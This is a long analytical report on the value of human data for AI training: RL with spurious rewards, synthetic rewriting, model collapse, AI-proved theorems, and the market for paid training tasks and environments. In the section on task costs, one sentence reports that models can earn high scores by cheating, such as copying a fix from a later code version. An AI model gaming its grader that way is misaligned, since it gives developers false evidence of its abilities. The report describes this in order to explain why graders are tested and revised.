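
If RL mostly draws out what a model has already learned, even bad scores might improve the model. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested several kinds of bad scores in *Spurious Rewards*, using Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model that Alibaba had trained heavily on mathematics. Before RL, it solved 49.4% of the 500 mathematics problems in MATH-500.

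| What earned a score of 1 | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | +29.1 points |
| A particular wrong answer | +24.1 points |
| A coin toss | +21.4 points |

Llama and OLMo, a fully open family of models, gained little from random scores or got worse.

Shao and colleagues noticed that Qwen often reasoned by writing computer code, although it couldn't run the code. During training on bad scores, the share of answers with such code rose from 65% to over 90%. They attribute this to the cap that GRPO puts on each update. The cap is relative to a token's current probability, so a typical limit of 20% lets a 1% probability rise only to 1.2%, but lets a 90% probability rise to 100%. Even training on random scores can therefore reinforce whatever the model was already likely to do.

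More use of code can't fully explain the gain from coin tosses. Qwen's answers were right 60.9% of the time when they used code and 28.0% when they didn't. At those rates, using code in every answer would have raised accuracy by 11.5 points, little more than half of that gain.

Qwen's training data may also have included the test problems. Gupta and Joshi report that when researchers gave Qwen the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the training experiment on newly generated calculation problems and found that correct scores produced steady improvement, while random scores made training unstable.

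Gupta and Joshi consider the cause unresolved, but the code habit and the memorised problems both came from the text Qwen had learned from. Some of the improvement on older benchmarks that researchers credit to RL therefore comes from that text. Correct scores still matter on problems the model cannot have seen.

### How much can one score teach?

A common argument against RL is that a score contains very little information. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, learning whether it succeeded provides, on average, this many bits:

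H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Learning whether an attempt succeeded provides 1 bit of information when the chance of success is 50%, and 0.08 bits when it is 1%. A page of text might contain 600 tokens. If each token is as hard to predict as a choice between four equally likely options, it provides 2 bits, so the page provides 1,200. By this measure, a model must make at least 1,200 attempts to get as much information as it could from reading one page.

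R1-Zero's 5.3 million scores provided at most 5.3 million bits of information. At 2 bits per token, that is as much as about 4,400 pages of text, or 15 books, and the model's pretraining text provided more than five million times as much. Yet training on the scores raised its accuracy on the AIME about fivefold, so the number of bits is evidently a poor guide to how much training improves a model.

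*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) offers one reason. Much of the information in a worked solution concerns wording and other details that don't affect whether it is right, while a score measures only success. A few bits can also select from a very large set of existing options. For example, twenty bits are enough to pick one book out of a million, provided the books have already been written.

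AlphaZero learned chess without studying human games. The result of a chess game provides at most 1.6 bits of information, but AlphaZero's search also worked out what could follow from each move. Everything about winning at chess follows from the rules, so a program with enough computing power can work it out without human examples. Mathematical proofs follow from axioms in the same way.

Reinforcement learning is a poor way to teach a model facts about the world. Suppose a model has to learn on which day of the year a little-known battle took place. If it guessed and received a score each time, it would need 183 attempts on average, and someone who knew the date would have to do the scoring. It could learn the same fact by reading one sentence. The argument from information therefore holds for facts that someone has to observe and record, but not for things a model can work out for itself.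 Human records of observed facts keep their value however good RL becomes.

### Mathematics that was in no human text

In the autumn of 2026, AI systems proved theorems that no person had been able to prove. On 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that solved or made progress on 372 problems. The model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each (Zvi Mowshowitz, *New Math from OpenAI*, 2026), so it solved or made progress on roughly 9% of them. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts over a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*, 2026).

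On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

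These results refute the idea that a model can only repeat what people have already written. Silver and Sutton had argued that progress in mathematics would have to come from beyond existing human work, as it did here. At least one of the proofs did more than rearrange known methods. OpenAI's model also proved the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about how hard it is to find approximate solutions. Scott Aaronson, in *The Mathocalypse* (2026), reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. The small models in *OMEGA* showed almost no such inventiveness.

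Even if RL mostly makes models more reliable, it could still contribute to such proofs. Suppose a proof takes 1,000 steps, and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete the proof about once in 23,000 attempts, so it would probably fail even if it had 256. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds 37% of the time. Greater reliability can therefore produce results that are new to everyone, even if the pretrained model could already do every individual step.

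The proofs alone don't show whether this is what happened, or how much of the systems' success came from RL, from pretraining or from the computing power used on each problem. To find out, someone would have to give the same problems to each model as it was before RL, with the same number of attempts.

The results also don't show that human data was unnecessary. Both companies' systems had learned from human mathematics, and people had posed the problems. Alpöge also guided Claude's approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as Mowshowitz quotes him in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). People have spent years writing most of the formal definitions and proofs in Mathlib, Lean's main library. A proof checker can confirm that a proof establishes a given statement, but people still had to make sure that the statement was the Riemann hypothesis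 as mathematicians understand it.

AlphaZero began with only the rules of chess, which define winning. The rules of logic don't determine which theorems are worth proving, so a program that began with only those rules could prove true statements forever without reaching one that anybody cared about. AI systems for mathematics learned from human work which questions matter and which ideas tend to be useful.

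Additional human-written solutions have probably lost value for the kinds of problems that models can already solve and programs can check, because a developer can get more solutions by running the model again. The new theorems are much weaker evidence about the value of the mathematics people had already written, because no system had to do without it. To test that value, researchers could train the same system without Mathlib, or without the published work in one branch of number theory, and see which of the theorems it could still prove.

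## Can model-written text replace human writing?

Reinforcement learning starts from a pretrained model, and pretraining takes trillions of tokens of text. People have put a limited amount of text online, while a model can write as much as a developer will pay for. If models learned as well from model-written text as from human writing, developers would have little reason to want more human writing.

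### How much human text is there?

The best-known estimate of how much text the indexed web holds comes from *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022), an Epoch AI paper heavily revised in 2024. Google's index contains roughly 250 billion web pages. At 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and 4 bytes per token, these pages hold about 440 trillion tokens. Allowing for the uncertainty in each number raised the central estimate to 510 trillion.

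The estimate assumes that only 10–40% of this text is good enough for training. It counts each token of that text 3 to 5 times, because a model can usefully read the same text several times. If a fifth of the text is good enough and each token counts four times, the total is about 400 trillion tokens. Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?*, an article that accompanied the revision, puts the total at about 300 trillion, with a 90% chance that the true figure is between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion. Both totals include repeated readings, so they represent only about 75–100 trillion tokens of distinct text.

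The largest training sets held about 10 trillion tokens in 2024 and had been growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate they would reach about 58 trillion in 2026 and 330 trillion in 2028. Epoch AI gave an 80% chance that developers would be using the whole stock of human text between 2026 and 2032. The estimated date depends on the method. In 2022, Epoch AI had expected high-quality text to run out by 2024, but later research showed that carefully filtered web pages can be as useful as books and papers, and that repeating text in training does little harm at first.

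The first year of that range is almost over, and outsiders can't tell how close developers are to the limit. OpenAI says only that GPT-6 Astra's training text exceeded ten trillion tokens. In the lecture *Synthetic Data Powering Pretraining*, Tramel (2026), who works on synthetic data at Nvidia, charted the training sets of open models, and none exceeded about 40 trillion tokens. Tramel also warns that repeating text helps less than it used to, because leading models now use only some of their parameters for each token, and the performance of such models starts to suffer after about two passes through the same text instead of four. That would halve Epoch AI's total.

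Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in December 2024 that pretraining as we know it would end because "we have but one internet". Eleven months later Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini models, said there were "no walls in sight". They could both be right if developers have found training data to add to what the internet provides.

### How rare things disappear

Suppose a collection of 1,000 recipes includes one for a dish cooked in only one valley. A model learns from the collection and writes 1,000 new recipes, in which each dish appears, on average, as often as before. There is a 37% chance that the valley's dish doesn't appear. If it is missing, and the next model learns only from the new recipes, that model can't learn it.

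| Recipes for the dish in the original 1,000 | Chance it is gone after 1 generation | After 5 generations | After 10 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 73% | 84% |
| 10 | under 0.01% | 4% | 18% |
| 100 | almost zero | almost zero | almost zero |

When each generation of models learns from the previous one's output, rare cases disappear and the output becomes increasingly similar. Researchers call this model collapse. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024), published in Nature, drew wide attention to it.

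In the recipe example, each generation throws away the text it learned from, which developers have no reason to do. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) tested whether keeping the old text helps by training a series of small language models, of 9 million to 125 million parameters, on simple children's stories. Later models got worse at predicting the original stories when each model's stories replaced the previous collection, but they did as well as the first model or better when the researchers added the new stories to everything already there.

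They also proved a version of this for linear regression, the fitting of a straight-line relationship to noisy data. Call the first model's error e. If each generation replaces the data, every round adds another e, so the error after n rounds is n × e. If the data accumulate, the batch from round i makes up only one part in i of the collection. It shifts the model 1/i as far, which adds 1/i² as much squared error. The total therefore stays below:

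e × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …) = e × π²/6 ≈ 1.64e

A larger collection doesn't by itself stop the error from growing. If the model writes an entirely new collection each round, as big as the accumulated one would have been, the errors add up as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows slowly but without limit. If e is the error after the first round, the error after 100 rounds is 100e with replacement, about 5.2e with ever-larger new collections, and at most 1.64e with accumulation. The small language models followed the same pattern, so the protection came from keeping the original text.

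The reply's experiment on children's stories hardly tested the variety of real human writing, because OpenAI's models had written the "original" stories. In a parallel test on photographs of faces, accumulation slowed the decline but didn't stop it. The generated faces still varied in major ways, such as gender, but no longer seemed to include details such as glasses. A limit on average error doesn't guarantee that rare details survive.

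### Rewriting a source or writing without one

In Tramel's example of rewriting, a web page states that California generated about 285 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2019, nearly a fifth of it from solar power. A model changes the wording but keeps the place, the year and both figures. A developer could instead ask the model for a textbook chapter on Californian energy without showing it any web page. Every figure would then have to come from what the model learned in training.

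Without a source, models also tend to repeat themselves. *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier*, an undated essay, reports that when Claude was asked for stories about a historic event, three of the four it wrote were about the Lighthouse of Alexandria.

Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models at Meta, with up to 3 billion parameters, to compare model-written text with ordinary web text in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*. Web text rewritten by a model worked no better alone than ordinary web text. In larger training runs, a mixture of one-third rewritten text and two-thirds web text reached the same prediction error as web text alone 5 to 10 times faster. Model-written textbook-style text did clearly worse alone than web text. Mixtures with one-third textbook-style text eventually beat web text alone, but mixtures with two-thirds did not.

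Earlier theoretical work suggested that even 1% of synthetic text could cause collapse. Kang and colleagues found no such damage from rewritten text, though the textbook results partly fitted the prediction. They studied a single round of training on synthetic text, so they can't rule out losses that build up over many rounds. Their web text was also unfiltered, and some of the speed-up may have come from cleaning it.

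### How far can rewriting stretch human text?

*BeyondWeb* (2025), by DatologyAI, a company that sells data curation, used better web text. Its researchers trained models with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens, half of which were always the same good web pages. Only the other half changed:

| The other 10 billion tokens | Average score on 14 tests |
|---|---|
| The same pages again | 45.5% |
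| Different, lower-quality web pages | 45.6% |
| Summaries of the same pages | 46.7% |
| More elaborate rewriting of the same pages | 49.2% |
| DatologyAI's full method | 50.4% |

Adding ten billion tokens of extra human writing barely raised scores, while rewriting text the model already had raised them by nearly four points. In larger tests, where 40% of the text was synthetic, DatologyAI's method raised scores by about seven points over plain web text for models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. Those tests overstate the value of rewriting, because the rewritten pages came from a better collection than the plain web text.

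In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) tested whether the human-written half of the training data is necessary. They used a small model to rewrite web pages in four formats, then trained 1.2-billion-parameter models on the results.

| Format of the rewritten pages | Score, rewritten text only | Score, half rewritten and half web text |
|---|---|---|
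| Mathematics problems | 15.2 | 15.3 |
| Tables | 13.7 | 14.8 |
| Questions and answers | 13.1 | 14.5 |
| Tutorials | 12.3 | 14.3 |

The web text in these mixtures scored only 11.8 on its own, so tutorials and web text worked better together than either did separately. Web text mainly helped with common sense, such as guessing what happens next in an everyday scene. The difference on mathematics problems was too small to matter. The best mixtures contained 60–80% rewritten text, about twice the share that Kang and colleagues recommend. Part of that gap is probably because Kang and colleagues measured how well models predict human prose, while Niklaus and colleagues used question-and-answer tests, which resemble some of the rewritten formats.

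Rewriting that is tidy but repetitive can also make worse training data. One model followed its instructions perfectly in a sample of 1,000 mathematics problems, but in a larger sample, 7,619 of its 10,000 outputs began with the same word. Another model finished only 68% of its solutions, yet models trained on its more varied output performed better. Human writers vary their text without being asked to.

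Two studies from 2026 measured how much new human text a model's rewrites of existing text can replace, and got very different results. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, trained a 300-million-parameter model on 200 million tokens of web text, plus up to 32 rewritten versions of each document. The benefit levelled off at about 32 versions, where it matched that of training on 1.48 times as much human text. The rewrites totalled about 3.7 billion tokens and helped as much as 96 million new human tokens would have, a ratio of nearly 40 to 1. Inserting model-written explanations of how each part of a document leads to the next worked better, matching the benefit of 1.8 times as much human text.

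Yu and Xiong (2026) were far more successful in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*. They used RL to train a rewriting model, rewarding it for good prose, faithfulness to the source and coverage of what the student model had not yet learned. A student with 1.1 billion parameters scored 51.7% on nine tests after training repeatedly on 2.2 billion tokens of human text, and 55.8% when it also trained on rewritten versions. It scored 55.6% after training on 56.8 billion tokens of human text without repetition, so on these tests rewriting made up for having 96% less human text.

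The nine tests were multiple-choice questions about science, common sense and language, and Yu and Xiong had turned many pages into questions and answers. Kim and colleagues measured how well their model predicted unseen web pages, which contain unusual names, opinions and phrasing. Rewriting seems much better at teaching what a page states than at reproducing the range of things people write. Yu and Xiong's rewritten text was also somewhat less varied than the human original.

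All these rewriting models had also been trained on human text, so they could have added knowledge that wasn't in the documents they rewrote. Kim and colleagues used a model from the Llama 3 family, which was trained on about 75,000 times as much text as the student. DatologyAI acknowledges that this may have happened in one of its own tests, in which a model continued half-finished documents. A developer that had already used all the human text in the world couldn't gain extra knowledge this way. The experiments therefore show that a small amount of human text can be made much more useful for training when it is rewritten by a model trained on far more.

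### What developers use

Rewriting text with a model is very cheap. Niklaus and colleagues produced 486 billion tokens in about 14,700 chip-hours. At the $2.50–$3 per chip-hour that Tramel assumes, that is about $40,000, or roughly $80 per billion tokens. People writing 40 words a minute, the speed that Villalobos and colleagues assume, would cost about $330,000 per billion tokens even at $1 an hour.

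Developers use model-written text on a large scale. According to Tramel, about 40% of the training text for Microsoft's Phi-4, a model from 2024, was synthetic. Nvidia's Nemotron-CC, an open collection of 6.3 trillion tokens, includes 1.9 trillion synthetic ones. Moonshot found for Kimi K2 that training once on each of ten different rewritings worked at least as well as training ten times on one rewriting. Microsoft's first Phi models relied heavily on textbook-style text, but later versions went back to mixing in web pages. *BeyondWeb* lists GPT-5 among the models whose developers report using or benefiting from rewritten text. These examples don't show how much human text today's leading models could do without.

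### Where new information comes from

Each way of making synthetic text still uses human work:

| Method | Human work it uses | What it can't supply |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting pages | The pages, and ordinary prose to mix in | Facts that neither the pages nor the rewriting model contains |
| Writing textbooks without a source | Everything the writing model learned from | The same, and often rare subjects |
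| Writing code or mathematics that a program checks | Existing code and problems, programming languages, the rules of proof | Facts that someone has to observe |

Like RL, rewriting is a poor source of facts that someone has to observe. If neither the source nor the rewriting model contains the result of yesterday's local election, repeated rewriting won't add it, except by luck. Rewriting helps with facts already in the source because a model often fails to learn them from one reading. Tramel cites an experiment in which varied rewriting helped a model with 8 billion parameters match one with 405 billion at recalling little-known facts.

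New information doesn't always need a human writer. A weather station can record tonight's temperature, a laboratory robot can run an experiment, and an AI agent can try a piece of software and report the error. Villalobos and colleagues expect models to need this kind of contact with the world to surpass human knowledge. Data gathered this way would help developers do without some human reporting. But people would still be the only source for what a witness saw, what a patient felt or how a village changed, unless a machine happened to record it. Information about tastes also has to come from people, since only an audience can show whether it still likes the same jokes.

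Science has plenty of published results but few records of how researchers reached them. Papers usually leave out failed experiments, odd measurements and arguments between colleagues. *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier* contrasts this with programming, where public sites preserve each change to a program and the discussion around it. A model can invent a plausible laboratory notebook, but the invented failures are not evidence of what fails in a real laboratory.

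### Which works lose value and which gain it

Works that mainly restate what others have published lose the most value. A developer with one good explanation of photosynthesis can have a model write fifty more, for different ages and in different formats, for almost nothing. The same is true of routine tutorials, news summaries and introductory textbooks on well-covered subjects. Polished writing also loses some of its advantage, since a model can tidy a clumsy page. When Niklaus and colleagues replaced half of their good web text with rewritten low-quality pages, the score rose from 11.8 to 13.0.

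Ordinary human prose keeps much of its total value because training mixtures still work better with it than without it. But rewriting further reduces the already tiny marginal value of one more blog post.

Works that are the only record of something become more useful when models can rewrite them. In the past, a model might have learned little from a single account of a rare operation, a dialect or a flood, because it trained on the account only once or twice. Now a developer can have one model restate the account in dozens of ways until another model learns it. The developer still needs the original, because rewriting other texts can't produce it. New reporting, field notes, measurements and records of failed attempts are valuable for the same reason, if they contain information the developer can't find elsewhere.

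## What do AI companies now pay people to make?

When no existing text contains what a model needs to learn, a developer can pay people to produce it. In 2023, Lee and colleagues estimated that a human choice between two answers cost $0.67. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the business for Epoch AI's newsletter, reported that by early 2026 developers were commonly paying $200 to $2,000 for a single task and a way of grading attempts at it. Writing such a task can take a professional several hours, while choosing between two short answers takes a few minutes.

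### From ratings to simulated workplaces

ChatGPT learned to converse partly from thousands of people at firms such as Scale AI and Surge AI, who wrote helpful replies and rated the model's own. In *The Laid-off Scientists and Lawyers Training AI to Steal Their Careers*, a feature for The Verge and New York Magazine, Josh Dzieza (2026) reports that the industry later began to worry about this approach because it produced models that sounded clever but were too unreliable for much real work. Programming was an exception, because software could test whether code ran. Developers therefore set out to build tests for other professions, and have paid billions of dollars for professionals to write down what counts as good work.

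Dzieza interviewed more than 30 people who do parts of this job. Some write rubrics, and others grade the rubrics. Some write an ideal answer, or explain each step towards it in the voice of a chatbot thinking aloud. Developers often want only requests their model can't yet handle, so people also write "stumpers", tasks meant to make the model fail.

The most elaborate work is called world-building at Mercor, a San Francisco company that recruits professionals to produce training data. Mercor puts lawyers, teachers, consultants or bankers into teams, gives each team its own email, calendar and chat accounts, and has them act out a project. One team might play the staff of a mining company deciding whether to build data centres. They produce a hundred or more files, including presentations, minutes and financial forecasts. A second team then uses the files to write tasks that a model working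 inside the imaginary company fails, along with a rubric and an ideal answer for each task.

Other suppliers build the software in which a model practises. Barber and Denain give the example of a copy of Airbnb, where the model has to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city for certain dates, and a program checks its answer. The first practice tasks were in mathematics and coding, but the people Barber and Denain interviewed expected the fastest growth in office work, such as filing expenses or updating customer records.

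AI companies still pay for simpler work. One former tutor told Dzieza that he listened to one-minute conversations at a tenth of their normal speed and marked, to the millisecond, when each person started and stopped talking.

### One job from start to finish

Dzieza follows a writer he calls Katya, who lost content marketing work when companies began using AI for it. An advertisement for copywriting from $45 an hour led her to Mercor, where an AI interviewer questioned her about her CV over a webcam. Some weeks later she received an offer, signed a contract, agreed to a background check and installed software that monitored her computer.

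She joined a chat channel where several hundred people were already working. For each task, she had to invent a request someone might send to a chatbot, write the ideal reply, and list in detail the criteria that made it ideal. Each task took a few hours, and then someone else reviewed it. At $45 an hour, she would earn $180 for a four-hour task. Mercor also has to pay the reviewer and takes its own share, so a price of several hundred dollars for a finished task is unsurprising.

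Nobody told Katya which company's model she was helping to train. The project stopped two days after she started, and a few days later a supervisor announced that the client had cancelled it. She had been counting on the money for a deposit on a flat.

Her next project involved rating real users' conversations with a chatbot. A later one was nearly the same as her first, except that she now also had to write requests the model would fail at. She got no extra time for each task and was paid $8 an hour less. Almost everyone Dzieza interviewed described the same rising demands, shorter time limits and falling pay.

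This pressure can ruin the product. One retail specialist's time limit for each task fell from eight hours to five, then to three and a half. She switched off the monitoring software, asked two chatbots how to change her request so that they couldn't answer it, and had another chatbot make the result sound human. The suppliers forbid this because their customers are paying for human expertise. A developer may therefore pay the price of human work for text that a model helped to write.

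### What people earn

Hourly rates vary widely. Columbia Journalism Review's *An AI company wanted to buy my reporting notes* (2026) describes a listing for journalists at up to $110 an hour, and Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) reports rates of $150 or more for specialists. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) reports that a few people earn $1,000 an hour, and compares writing a rubric to designing the bar exam.

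A high hourly rate doesn't guarantee a good income. *The work of helping AI destroy work* (The Star, 2026) reports Mercor's claim that it pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. That averages about $133 each a day, or three hours' work at Katya's starting rate.

There is less evidence about generalists, who need no professional qualification. AI Productivity, a website about AI tools, reports that Mercor had roughly 5,000 people on a project called Musen and offered lower hourly pay on its successor. Mercor told workers that the new project would be steadier and let them work more hours each week. The cut suggests that ordinary human judgements are losing value even while the market as a whole grows, though we can't tell from one project how common such cuts are.

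### Mercor and its rivals

Mercor's revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, up 70%, according to Zhidongxi's *The AI "data factory" behind OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), a Chinese summary of The Information's report on a financial document. About 91% of that revenue came from model developers, and Mercor paid about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors. Its gross margin rose from about 27% in 2025 to 33% in the second quarter of 2026.

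The 70% growth figure may compare the first half of 2026 with the previous six months, rather than with a year earlier as Zhidongxi reports. Growth of 70% from a year earlier would put revenue in the first half of 2025 at about $361 million. But Zhidongxi also says that the $614 million exceeded revenue for the whole of 2025, which would mean revenue fell to less than $253 million in the second half of that year. That is unlikely for a company growing so fast.

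Mercor said in July that it had reached $2 billion in annual recurring revenue (Lazarus, 2026, *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup*). That figure is one recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so it is much higher than the company's revenue over the past year. Mercor also reports gross revenue, which includes the money it passes on to contractors (Dina, 2026, *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*).

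In November, Mercor raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, twice its valuation in October 2025. Its chief executive wrote in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) that its network contains more than five million experts. Mercor pays 30,000 people on a given day, or about 0.6% of that network.

Its rivals are also large. Handshake, a job site for students and graduates, added an AI training division in 2025 that reached $1 billion in gross revenue within fifteen months, according to Columbia Journalism Review. In January 2026, Kourabi and Patel estimated Surge AI's revenue at close to $1 billion a year. Outsiders' estimates for these private companies can differ by more than half. Kourabi and Patel put Scale AI's 2024 revenue at more than $1.4 billion, whereas Bloomberg had reported about $870 million.

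Human data is also commercially sensitive, because a list of the tasks a developer is buying would show a competitor where its next model is likely to improve. Kourabi and Patel report that several laboratories mostly stopped buying from Scale AI after Meta absorbed much of it, because they didn't want Meta to see which data they most wanted. Meta paused its own work with Mercor after a security breach in March 2026.

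### What a task or an environment costs

Barber and Denain spoke to people at environment startups, frontier laboratories and newer AI companies, and collected these prices:

| Purchase | Usual price |
|---|---|
| One task with its grader | $200–$2,000 |
| An especially complex software task | up to $20,000, but rarely |
| A copy of an ordinary website | about $20,000 |
| A detailed copy of a product such as Slack | about $300,000 |
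| A supplier's contract for three months | hundreds of thousands of dollars, or over a million |

Some of these figures come from sellers, who gain if buyers think high prices are normal. But a researcher at one of the newer AI companies that buy such tasks confirmed the price range for a single task.

An expensive environment can be cheap per task. If a $300,000 copy of Slack supports 300 tasks that cost $1,000 each, the total is $600,000, or $2,000 per task. Developers can also reuse the environment for their next model. According to Kourabi and Patel, OpenAI has bought hundreds of website copies, and buyers pay for each copy once.

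Two founders told Barber and Denain that exclusive rights to an environment cost four or five times as much as non-exclusive ones. The higher price may only replace what the seller would have earned from other customers, so it doesn't prove that keeping an environment from rivals is worth a great deal in itself.

The main difficulty is quality. A model may earn a high score by cheating, for example by finding the fix in a later version of the code it was supposed to repair, so builders have to test and revise a grader many times to prevent this. The task must also be hard but possible. Several interviewees wanted the model to succeed in at least 2–3% of attempts. One said that if it never succeeds, another person should solve the task without seeing the answer to prove it is possible.

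One founder said that finding experts was easier than supervising them. A researcher asked how a company could be sure that its contractors weren't just using AI. Large suppliers can charge for checking the work as well as finding the people, though developers increasingly do both themselves.

Kourabi and Patel think Anthropic buys from more than a dozen companies that build training environments, probably to create enough competition to lower prices. OpenAI uses fewer suppliers but spends more in total, and is building its own team to avoid paying suppliers' margins.

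### Buying the records of real work

A developer can buy the documents from a real project instead of paying people to act one out. In October 2026, the reporter Jules Roscoe wrote in Columbia Journalism Review that Handshake had offered to buy her working papers. The company wanted everything from one story, including the pitch, notes, interview transcripts, replies to public-records requests, drafts, the editor's changes, the published article and any correction.

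Handshake offered $1,000 for each such "case", which had to contain at least fifty documents of varied length in at least three file types, so it was paying at most $20 per document. In its message, Handshake called the progression from draft to correction "the single most useful thing a newsroom holds for us". The unpublished documents show what the reporter knew at each stage, what the editor thought was wrong and how the reporter fixed it.

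Invented documents can cost more. One of Dzieza's interviewees recalled working 16-hour days to produce files for an imaginary company. If five people did that for three days at $50 an hour, they would earn $12,000, or $120 per file if they produced a hundred. The files would still lack the accidents and misunderstandings of a real project.

Handshake would pay $1,000 for a story that may have taken a reporter weeks. But the work is already done and thousands of other reporters have similar documents, so a buyer has little reason to pay more. The price also doesn't account for other people with an interest in the documents, such as sources who agreed to speak to a journalist but not to help train a model. Roscoe saw no ethical reason to accept because she did not want to contribute to technology being developed to replace her.

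Handshake told her it wanted the documents to test AI on real professional work. The same documents could also be used for training, because tests and training tasks both need files, a problem and a known result.

Code is another kind of working record. Kourabi and Patel believe demand is high enough for buyers to acquire failed startups just for their private code. A startup with little value as a business can still have bugs, repairs and tests in its code that a developer can turn into tasks.

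### Does human data cost more than computing power?

In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, Zhu and Kang estimated that data labelling cost about 3.1 times as much as the computing power for training leading models in 2024.

They added up estimated revenue for labelling companies, including Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor and Labelbox, and divided the total by the computing cost of training leading models released that year, such as GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3. The computing cost covers only each model's final training run. It leaves out earlier experiments, failed runs, unreleased models and the cost of building data centres, as their footnotes partly acknowledge.

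The labelling companies' revenue, by contrast, includes data for experiments and unreleased models, and purchases by customers who trained none of the models on the list. That revenue was 3.1 times the cost of the final runs, but if those runs made up a tenth of the computing power that developers used for research, it would be 0.31 times the cost of research computing. However, the revenue leaves out what developers pay people they hire directly, so it understates the cost of labelling.

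Zhu and Kang also report that labelling costs grew 88-fold from 2023 to 2024, while computing costs grew only 1.3-fold. They attribute the 88-fold figure largely to Mercor, whose annual recurring revenue grew from $1 million to $100 million. That $99 million increase is small beside Scale AI's $870 million, so it could hardly account for growth in the industry's total. The 88-fold figure looks like an average of the companies' separate growth rates. If one company grows from $500 million to $1 billion and another from $1 million to $100 million, their average growth is 51-fold, but their combined revenue only slightly more than doubles.

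Zhu and Kang's two case studies use assumed prices for data. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, spent about $500,000 on computing power for RL on its M1 model, using about 140,000 examples. At $100 each, the examples would have cost $14 million, or 28 times as much as the computing power. But Zhu and Kang don't know what MiniMax paid, and acknowledge that another model could have supplied the answers. In the second case, SkyRL-SQL, researchers used $360 of computing power and 600 examples to train a model to query databases. Zhu and Kang price the examples at $60,000, or 167 times as much as the computing power. The ratio is so high partly because the researchers started from a model that someone else had already pretrained.

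Company accounts provide a better test. Epoch AI divided the spending of three developers into categories:

| Spending, in millions of dollars | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing for research and training | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Computing to serve customers | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Everything else, including staff | 2,900 | 134 | 120 |
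| Everything else ÷ research and training computing | 0.71 | 0.94 | 0.66 |

Each company would have spent less on human data than on computing for research and training even if all the money in the third row had gone to data and none to salaries or rent. The Chinese companies' figures come from documents they had to publish before selling shares. Anthropic's come from press reports, and Epoch AI assumes that Anthropic's reported training costs were all for computing. If those costs included some purchases of data, the ratio could be higher.

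Anthropic's more recent accounts make a ratio of 3.1 look even less plausible. Sacra, which researches private companies, puts Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense at $18.8 billion for the first nine months of 2026 and $9.9 billion for the third quarter, which leaves $8.9 billion for the first half. These figures include the cost of serving customers, so they overstate what Anthropic spent on training. In the second quarter, Anthropic earned $11.6 billion in revenue and spent $5.6 billion on compute, its largest operating expense (Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*).

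Mercor's revenue from all model developers in the same six months was about $559 million, or 6% of Anthropic's expense alone. Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on RL environments over a year, according to a 2025 report that Barber and Denain cite. They compare this with the $19 billion OpenAI was projected to spend on research computing in 2026 and conclude that computing costs will far exceed spending on environments.

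The costs of human work and computing power are closer for a single task. Mechanize, a company that sells environments, estimates that a developer uses about $2,400 of computing power to train on one task. If the task costs $200 to $2,000 to make, the human work costs 8% to 83% as much as the computing power. Mechanize benefits from this comparison because it suggests that buying cheap, faulty tasks wastes expensive computing power. The argument is still sound, and it explains why developers will pay well for quality even though human data is a small part of their budgets.

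A developer that pays $1,000 for a task expects it to be worth at least that much, even with AI feedback and synthetic data available. Mercor's growth therefore shows that some new human work has substantial marginal value, though we can't tell from the price how much more than that the work is worth. When developers take existing works without paying, we have no such evidence of the works' value.

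### Will the demand last?

Each task becomes less useful as models improve. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees suggested dropping a task once a model succeeds about 70% of the time. The developer then needs a harder task, which creates more work for people who can write one. Eventually, few people may be able to write a problem that the model fails. One interviewee thought demand for mathematics might already be shrinking, and AI systems have since proved theorems that no mathematician had been able to prove.

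But better reasoning doesn't give a model facts about a particular workplace. Foody points out that professional work depends on a company's own practices as well as on general skill. Someone has to tell a model who approves expense claims at a certain hospital, for example, although the hospital could put the rule in a document for the model to read instead of training the model on it.

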